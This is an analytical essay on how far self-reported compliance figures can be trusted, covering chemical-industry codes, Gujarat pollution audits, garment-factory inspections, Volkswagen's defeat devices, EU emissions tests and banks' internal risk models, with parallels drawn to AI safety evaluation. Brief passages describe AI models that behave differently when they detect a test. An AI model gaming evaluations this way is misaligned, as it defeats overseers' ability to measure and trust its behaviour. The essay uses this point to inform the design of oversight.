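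If the early effect was real, the code reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that this was because preventing accidents and reducing pollution had different costs and benefits for firms. An accident exposes a firm to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by being more careful. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and since the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of them. On this view, self-regulation works better when the firm itself bears the cost of failure.

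Neither study tested this interpretation. Plant managers may instead have prioritised safety because the programme began as a response to Bhopal. The outcome measures also differ, since plants estimate their own chemical releases, while a death at work is hard to overlook. But the idea is plausible, and if it is right, an AI developer's own metrics deserve more trust when they cover failures that drive away its customers than when they cover harm to people who never use the product.

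### What outside certification added

From 2005 every member had to hire accredited auditors to examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Non-members faced no such requirement, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry equally.

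The accident counts in Li and colleagues' 2014 draft show the idea.

| | Accidents, 1995–2004 | Accidents, 2005–2010 | Change in yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 32 (3.2 a year) | 23 (3.8 a year) | +0.6 |
| Non-members | 59 (5.9 a year) | 36 (6.0 a year) | +0.1 |

On these raw counts, members did slightly worse after certification, by about half an accident a year across several hundred plants, which could easily be chance. The full analysis adjusts for inspections, penalties and lasting differences between plants, and it finds no significant effect either. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), covers 1,136 plants and also finds no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Accidents were so rare, though, that only a large effect would have been detectable.

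Pollution data do not have that problem, because plants report releases every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on average emissions. The result held under several statistical assumptions.

The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues shows how a less careful analysis could have made certification look successful. In a simple comparison, the gap in average emissions between member and non-member plants narrowed by 58,000 pounds after certification began. But members started with much higher emissions, so equal percentage cuts would also narrow the gap. For example, if members went from 150,000 pounds to 100,000 and non-members from 60,000 to 40,000, both would have cut emissions by a third, and the gap would have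 narrowed by 30,000 pounds. When Vidovic and colleagues compared percentage changes, they found no significant difference between the groups overall. Members showed some signs of doing better in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed time to work.

The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that certification did not require any particular level of emissions. Auditors confirmed only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. Third parties monitored the companies, but no independent body set the standards, and a company could pass an honest audit while polluting as much as before.

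That can't be the whole explanation. ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certificate, also covers management systems and not emissions, yet Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, which found that plants certified to it reduced pollution more than uncertified plants. The certified plants had chosen to seek a certificate, while Responsible Care imposed one on members that had joined years earlier. Some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may therefore come from differences between plants that volunteer for an audit and plants that don't, although both studies tried to allow for this.

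### The dispute over 33/50

The 33/50 programme had almost the opposite design. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995, compared with 1988. It invited more than 8,000 firms, and almost 1,200 pledged to take part. The EPA chose both the chemicals and the targets, and the law already required plants to report their releases. But the agency promised not to penalise firms that declined to join or missed the targets.

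The EPA declared success because participants had cut their releases by 51%. But non-participants had cut theirs by 38%. Participants ended with 49% of their original releases and non-participants with 62%, so participants' releases were about 21% lower than if they had only matched the non-participants' cuts. Even this comparison may overstate the programme's effect, because the baseline was three years before the programme started and some of the cuts came before any company had made a pledge.

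Economists disagree about how much of the remaining difference the programme caused. According to Innes and Sam (2008), a 1999 study found significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna replied in 2007 that the effect vanished once they accounted for year-to-year changes that affect all firms. Emissions were falling everywhere, so a method that ignores the general trend overstates the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran also found no reduction in several key industries when she weighted the chemicals by their danger to health.

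Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed about 20,000 plants, using difference-in-differences to remove the general trend. They estimated that participation cut toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by as much as 66% while the programme ran, and found further cuts of 20–30% between its end and 2013. Participants adopted more measures to prevent pollution at its source, such as production changes, which could explain why the benefits lasted.

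Hoang and colleagues also found that participants reduced their releases of hundreds of chemicals that the programme did not cover, by up to 27% while it ran and by up to 60% afterwards. They see this as a beneficial side effect, since a firm that redesigns a process may eliminate several pollutants at once. But the same pattern would appear if the firms that joined were already becoming cleaner for other reasons. After the programme closed, the estimated cuts were larger for the chemicals it had never covered than for the 17 it had, which looks at least partly like self-selection.

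It is therefore hard to say whether 33/50 did better than Responsible Care because of its numerical target and compulsory reporting. The optimistic estimates would support that explanation, but the pessimistic ones suggest that even a clear, independent standard achieves little when firms can ignore it without penalty.

### Effects that member comparisons miss

All of the pollution studies rely on figures that the companies supplied. Reporting was compulsory, but if joining a programme changes how carefully a firm estimates its releases, the data will show a change in pollution that did not happen. Solving this problem requires separate measurements of what the plants released, even when a study follows the same plants for many years.

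Comparing members with non-members also misses any effect the programme had on both. Responsible Care may have spread safer methods to customers and suppliers outside the association, or led campaigners to scrutinise firms that had not joined more closely. King and Lenox found that non-members began improving faster after 1990. If the programme caused this, the comparison makes one of its benefits look like a failure by its members.

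Responsible Care could have forestalled legislation, but comparing members with non-members would not reveal this effect, because a law would have covered both. Legislation seems to have followed anyway. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Plant data cannot show whether those rules would have come sooner without Responsible Care, or whether the industry's own code made them easier to write.

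These studies also cannot show what a real penalty would have done, because the association never imposed one. They show only the effect of adding auditors to a code with lax standards and no expulsions, not whether auditing works in general. Every member faced the same certification rules, so the data cannot show whether auditors would have been stricter if someone other than the audited company had chosen and paid them. Researchers have since tested that question in a field experiment.

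## Field experiments on who chooses and pays the checker

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half the plants in two regions from choosing and paying their own auditors.

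### Auditors hired by the plant

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure several air and water pollutants, and send the results to the regulator. The government sets the legal limits, so the standard was independent of both plants and auditors. The rules looked strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

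But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, then about $480, while a complete set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 stayed in the old system as a control group. For the other 233, the economists picked the auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the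 auditor's visit.

In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the economists calculated

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings,

and then averaged the errors. If an auditor reported 140 where the back-check found 240, for example, and the standard deviation was 100, the error was −1. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

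Late in the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% as above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

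Reported emissions can bunch just under a limit for honest reasons. Plants may buy just enough cleaning equipment to comply, or the government may have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the true emissions would also bunch, and the back-checks showed that they did not.

Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could also have run their filters harder on those days. This might account for some of the low readings, but not for why the back-checks found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. Invented figures explain both patterns, because an auditor who has not measured anything can write down a number slightly below the limit, which passes without looking suspiciously good.

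The pattern extended to the other pollutants.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit: auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit: back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit: auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit: back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

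Of every 100 readings at control plants (each plant had several), 44 were actually over the limit, but auditors reported only 15 as over. At treatment plants, 38 of every 100 were over, and auditors reported 33. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, although some bunching remained. The bunching and the drop both fit the theory's predictions.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The treatment plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks at the same time, and accuracy pay was added a year later. The experiment gives a reliable estimate of the effect of the whole package, but it can't separate the effects of the individual parts.

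The experiment can rule out the explanation that honest auditors volunteered for the new system and dishonest ones stayed away, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once in the second year. The same firms were more truthful when the incentives changed. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years, they found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant.

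Accuracy pay started later than the other changes, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. Just as it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to control plants. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but its timing was not random, so the conclusion depends on nothing else having changed for the treatment plants at that moment. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that they could be back-checked there too.

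There is only an argument for random assignment and central payment, though it is a good one. Auditors who receive a higher fee without supervision can keep the extra money. Back-checks do little if plants can still seek out lenient auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A scheme that copies only one of the parts therefore may not reproduce the result in Gujarat.

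According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and their work double-checked.

### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, the economists had pollution measured again at plants in both groups, including those that had not submitted audits. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant.

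The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11. They argue against capping the readings because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A plant can cut its pollution a great deal and still exceed the limit. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would leave the average plant at almost five times the limit.

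The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator set penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits made detection more likely for every violator, but only the worst violators faced a penalty large enough to justify the cost of cleaning up.

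Outside auditors may have achieved more in Gujarat than under Responsible Care because they measured pollution against a legal limit, for a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about 10% of these plants in the year before the study. Under Responsible Care, outside auditors certified management systems, and the trade association expelled nobody. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

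### Customers as enforcers

Where the state is weak, a firm's customers can sometimes impose penalties instead. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of managers and workers, but did little to enforce the law. A group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, decided to enforce it on their own suppliers. Their organisation, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, could suspend a factory from supplying any of the 29 buyers if it failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

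*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, by Boudreau, reports an experiment with 84 of these suppliers in 2017 and 2018. She randomly chose 41 to enter the Alliance's committee programme at once, and the other 43 joined after the study. The Alliance gave four members of each committee two days of training and approved a plan of the activities that the law required. It then monitored each factory intensively for six months. The committee had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity, and if it repeatedly failed to do so, the factory moved closer to suspension.

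Boudreau's team visited the factories to take its own measurements. After about five months, 56% of committees in the treatment group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the control group. The treatment group also scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the law and about 0.16 higher on an index of safety. For example, its workers were more likely to be wearing the right protective equipment. Boudreau found no sign that the programme reduced wages, jobs or productivity.

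A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the compliance gap was as large as before. The safety gap had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gains came from better-managed factories, where compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 at the others. The threat of losing customers seems to have had little effect on factories that lacked the capacity to respond.

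The Alliance's own records made the programme look better than it was. At the second visit, Boudreau's team found that committees at 13 of the 36 participating factories had never done a risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded one for each of them. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. Factories that stood to lose 29 customers had good reason to send in convincing paperwork, and only the researchers checked it systematically.

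Official injury counts would have been misleading too. Recorded injuries were about 25% higher in the treatment group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of workers visiting factory clinics was about 15% lower. Boudreau argues that stronger committees made the factories safer and also encouraged workers to report minor injuries. The clinic data cover only 62 factories, so they are suggestive at best. But any count that depends on people reporting problems can rise while safety improves.

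Boudreau measured what close monitoring of one law adds when a serious private penalty already exists, not what the penalty does. The control factories also supplied the Alliance's members and could also be suspended, for instance for failing to repair their buildings. A study she cites, by Amengual and Distelhorst, came closer to measuring the effect of a penalty. They found that a failing audit grade led Gap's suppliers to improve when it came with the threat of fewer orders. The Bangladesh sample was also small, and no worker died at any of the factories during the study, so the experiment can't show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza.

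### Which auditors find more violations

Large brands also pay for routine audits of their suppliers, but these audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and recorded 6.5 per audit on average. The study used fixed effects to compare each factory only with itself.

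Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after Short and colleagues allowed for factories' tendency to improve between audits. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would typically record one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams with at least one woman recorded 5–7% more violations than all-male teams. Having a graduate degree made no clear difference.

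This was not an experiment, but the company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which would make serious bias less likely. The larger problem is that nobody repeated the audits. A higher count of faults probably means that the auditors missed fewer, but some auditors may have been stricter about trivial ones.

The effect of payment is much smaller than that of the reforms in Gujarat, where auditors reported more than twice as many readings over the limit at treatment plants as at control plants. One possible reason is that the Gujarat reforms also included back-checks and accuracy pay. Another is that plants in the old Gujarat system could choose their own auditor, whereas brands nearly always decided which suppliers the company would audit. A supplier that pays for the audit but can't switch auditors has less influence over the result. If that explains the difference,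 choosing the auditor matters more than paying for the audit, but the two settings are too different for this comparison to be conclusive.

### When the object is hard to measure

The auditors in Gujarat measured physical quantities with standard instruments, and many knowingly reported false numbers. When the work requires judgement, an evaluator can favour the client without lying. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give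 a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

The bias appeared even though both groups used established scoring systems, but not every expert showed it. Murrie, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in this line of work try to be objective.

Back-checks are less useful for such judgements, because honest evaluators disagree with one another. Suppose that an auditor shades every result by an amount *b*, and that honest measurements of the same thing typically differ by *σ*. The average gap between the auditor's results and the back-checks will stand out from chance, at about two standard errors, only after roughly

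*n* = (2*σ* ÷ *b*)²

back-checks. If the auditor shades results by 50 and honest readings differ by 10, a single back-check is enough. If honest readings differ by 100, it takes 16. With only two or three back-checks, accuracy pay would then mostly reward luck.

Some AI safety metrics are more like smokestack readings than forensic opinions. Suppose a developer reports that a model gave acceptable answers to 95% of 1,000 test requests. An outside laboratory with access to the same model and grader could test it on 1,000 similar requests. Two honest results would differ by less than two percentage points about 95% of the time, so the laboratory could easily expose a false claim of 99%. A judgement about whether a model might one day deceive its developer is more like a forensic opinion. If a second evaluator disagrees with the first, that doesn't show that either was dishonest, so it matters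 more who chose them.

Random assignment is also harder when the work is complex. Duflo and colleagues suggest that each assignment should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations in the supply-chain data, but that loss may be worth accepting if experience with the client reveals problems that a newcomer would miss. There may also be few qualified auditors to choose from. A small number of large audit firms could have more reputation to protect than the dozens of small ones in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

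Even a perfect back-check tests only whether the auditor reported the measurement truthfully. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and with the same methods. If a plant had released some other poison, both would have missed it. Similarly, if an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test (evaluation awareness), an outsider who reruns the developer's test can miss the same behavior the developer missed.

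## Reported figures compared with independent measurement: cars, banks and drug trials

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software turned the exhaust controls fully on only when it detected an official test, much as some AI models behave differently when tested. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the excess pollution, because the cars passed it. Engineers found the pollution by measuring emissions on the road.

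Cars and banks are the closest parallels to an AI developer's own safety metric. In both industries, regulators judged firms by numbers the firms supplied, and outsiders could later compare those numbers with what happened. Drug trials differ slightly because researchers could once choose their measure of success after seeing the results, and then lost that freedom.

A reported figure can look better than reality because a firm lied, chose a favourable metric, or tuned its product to a test it knew in advance. Suppose a car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre in ordinary use. A carmaker that measures 150 and reports 100 has lied. If it reports accurately but tests the car on a gentle downhill route where it emits 100, it has chosen a favourable metric. If the government picks the route and the carmaker sets up the engine to emit 100 at exactly the speeds the route requires,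 it has tuned the car to the test. Choosing and tuning may be legal, but they also understate what the car emits in ordinary use.

### How cars passed in the laboratory

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker needs type-approval, a certificate that a prototype meets the legal requirements. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains that national authorities grant the certificate and accredit the technical services that test the cars, sometimes on the carmaker's premises. A certificate from one country is valid across the EU. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) reported that carmakers could therefore choose among 28 authorities, and that the technical services earned fees for witnessing tests in the carmakers' laboratories.

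Carmakers knew exactly what the test involved, although they did not write it. Until 2017, the car ran on rollers for 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. Some carmakers also took advantage of loose rules on preparing the car, by disconnecting the alternator so that the engine did not have to charge the battery, or by choosing favourable tyre pressures, brake adjustments and test-car weights. From 2009 the EU set targets for the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which made a low test result more valuable.

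### The widening gap in fuel use

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official and real emissions for many years. It calculates

gap = (emissions on the road − official emissions) ÷ official emissions.

The ICCT's long-run figures come from a German website where drivers record their mileage and fuel. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the ICCT puts the average gap between official and real-world CO2 values at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016.

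According to earlier ICCT estimates that the European Court of Auditors cites, cars' official CO2 emissions fell from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2016, while their emissions on the road fell only from 182 to 165. The gap therefore grew from 12 grams to 47. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the evidence, confirms that driving style, traffic and the way a car is equipped all have a large influence on emissions, so no official figure can match every driver's experience. But these causes can explain a steady gap more easily than a growing one, because drivers would have had to become far more wasteful in 15 years to account for the increase.

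In 2017 the EU began replacing the old test with a longer and faster one that closed some of the loopholes. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. Drivers and roads can't have differed much within one year, so the old test probably caused most of the 30% gap.

The gap has since widened slightly again. It was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, according to fuel meters in about 8 million cars, not counting plug-in hybrids. The drivers' website gives only 11–12% for those years, probably in part because it covers few company cars, which tend to have larger gaps. The ICCT has long argued for more independent testing of cars in use. One of its researchers, Uwe Tietge, told CleanTechnica in *ICCT* (2017) that the American gap had grown much less because such testing was standard there. American cars and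 rules also differ in other ways, however.

Carmakers have also declared emissions that were too high. The EU planned to set its targets after 2021 as percentage cuts from a starting point that depended on results in the new test, so a carmaker could make its later targets easier by declaring high figures. If its cars emitted 100 grams and it declared 104.5, a 30% cut would take it to about 73 grams instead of 70. In 2018 the European Commission examined 114 newly approved vehicles and found that the declared figures were on average about 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and 15% higher in the worst case. The direction of the error changed when the incentive did, which is good evidence that incentives influenced the declared figures. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

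### A favourable assumption about plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap. On average, cars registered in 2021 emitted 265% more on the road than their official figure, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, about five times the official figure. The main cause is the formula that regulations use to estimate the share of distance driven on electricity. For example, a car might emit 150 grams per kilometre when running on its engine and none when running on its battery. If the formula puts the electric share at 80%, the official figure is 30 grams. If the true share is 40%, the car emits 90 grams, three times as much, even if the laboratory measurements are correct.

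Regulators chose this formula, so having an independent body set the standard did not guarantee a good metric. But they could correct it once they had data from the road. They adjusted it in 2025 and plan another correction in 2027, though newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Peter Mock, who heads the ICCT in Europe, says even the 2025 version does not estimate road emissions accurately.

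These gaps have weakened the EU's climate policy. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, official emissions from new cars fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 1%. A regulator looking only at the official figure would have thought that combustion engines were becoming much cleaner.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The ICCT also commissioned the study that led to Volkswagen's exposure. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) and colleagues at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on set routes in California and used portable equipment to measure their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

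In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. The company had installed a "defeat device", software that kept the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. The software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure (EPA notice, quoted in Scientific American, *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). Nearly half a million of the cars were in the United States (Yacobucci 2015), and Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide.

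Volkswagen committed the fraud by fitting its cars with prohibited software and hiding it from regulators, without having to falsify any readings. The company later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, several governments retested diesel cars and found that almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. A European Parliament inquiry concluded that most carmakers had used defeat devices. But the gap between laboratory and road did not prove fraud by itself, because a car designed only for a gentle 20-minute test would produce a similar pattern. To tell the two apart, investigators need to know why the car behaves differently, which usually means examining its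 software or the company's documents.

Since May 2016, carmakers seeking approval in the EU have had to declare every strategy their cars use to control emissions, including any that operate only under certain conditions. If investigators later find an undeclared strategy, they can show that the company broke the rules without proving what its engineers intended.

The penalties differed greatly between the United States and the EU. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty in the United States, and to spend billions more on reducing pollution and promoting electric cars. By early 2019 no EU country had penalised a carmaker for breaching the type-approval rules, although some had acted under other laws. For example, Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the most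 Dutch law allowed for unfair commercial practices.

### What road testing changed

The EU then added a test on public roads to the laboratory test. A car carrying measuring equipment drives through towns, on country roads and on motorways, and its nitrogen oxide emissions must stay below a limit both overall and in town. The limit for diesel cars was at first 168 milligrams per kilometre, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. The Commission had initially proposed 128.

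Even this lenient limit seems to have had a large effect. Diesel cars approved under the two previous sets of rules emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams on average on the road. By November 2018, 463 diesel car types from 28 brands had met the new standard. Pumping up the tyres could not have achieved this, and the European Court of Auditors attributes the improvement mainly to more effective exhaust-cleaning equipment.

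The comparison may make the new cars look better than they are, because their figures come from a test that their makers knew about. The road test leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C, so a carmaker could still design a car to be clean only under the conditions tested. Independent organisations are now allowed to run their own tests, but the high cost may limit how many they do.

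### Why regulators let banks measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, regulators sorted loans into broad groups. A bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros of unsecured lending to a company, whether the company was solid or close to bankruptcy.

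This gave banks a reason to make the riskiest loans in each group, because those loans paid more interest and required no more capital. From 2007 the Basel II rules let banks estimate the risk themselves. In the simpler version, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by regulators converts the estimate into required capital. The bank must hold about 5.2 euros of capital per 100 euros lent if its estimate is 0.38%, and about 6.1 euros if it is 0.54%, so a lower estimate saves the bank money.

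There was a reasonable case for trusting these estimates. Banks know far more about their borrowers than regulators do, and a good model discourages reckless lending by making it expensive. In Germany, the models also received more scrutiny than most self-defined metrics do. Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect capital requirements. A bank had to show that it had used the model for at least three years, and then check it against actual defaults every year.

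### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the accuracy of these estimates using the German central bank's records of large corporate loans from 2008 to 2012. They concentrated on the 45 banks that had adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank used its own estimates to determine how much capital it had to hold against some loans but not others.

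Where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, banks predicted on average that 1.8% of loans would default within a year, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did, depending on the year. Where the estimates did not affect this requirement, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The financial crisis could explain why banks underestimated defaults in 2008, but not why they did so only where it reduced the capital they had to hold, or why this continued during the recovery.

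The two groups of loans might still have differed in other ways. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that were borrowing from two banks in the same year, one whose estimate counted towards capital and one whose estimate did not. The probability of default depends on the company rather than the loan, so the two banks' estimates should have been about the same. The estimates that counted were 22–29% lower than those that did not.

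Underestimation was greatest for the loans that looked safest, where the formula rewards a lower estimate most.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults ÷ predicted defaults | Capital per €100, from the bank's estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
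| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Some of this pattern would appear even without bias, because the lowest estimates include those that are too low by accident. But accidental errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and actual defaults exceeded the highest estimates too. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if the formula had used actual default rates, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans.

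Banks charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%. This suggests they knew more about the risk than they reported, although Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

Banks could underestimate defaults without anyone entering a false number. When an existing loan came under the new rules, its estimate did not suddenly fall. But banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that bank staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not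 about outright fraud.

Models that supervisors had approved were better at predicting which borrowers would default than models awaiting approval. A regulator could still use the models to tell which loans were riskier, but not how much capital a bank needed. A safety score can likewise rank products in roughly the right order while making all of them look safer than they are.

### Different banks, same borrower

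American data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks in the same loan syndicate, a group of banks that lend to one company together. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, even when they compared each bank only with itself at other times. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information. In the paper's 2014 version, the average estimated probability of default differed between banks by as much as one percentage point.

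Banks can disagree about a borrower without being biased. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as incentives. Stronger evidence of bias is that the estimates were lower at the banks that had most to gain from low ones, which the German study also found.

Banks also measure the risk of their own trading. A bank reports its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on, say, only one trading day in 100. Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate figure of this kind should fail two or three times. Required capital is

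capital = *k* × value-at-risk,

where regulators raise the multiplier *k* if losses exceeded the bank's figure too often in the past year.

This check compares the bank's prediction with an outcome, but the penalty may be too small. Suppose the honest figure is 100 and *k* is 3, so the bank needs 300 in capital. If it reports 50 and regulators respond by raising *k* to 4, it needs only 200. Unless regulators do more, the bank gains by underreporting even after they catch it.

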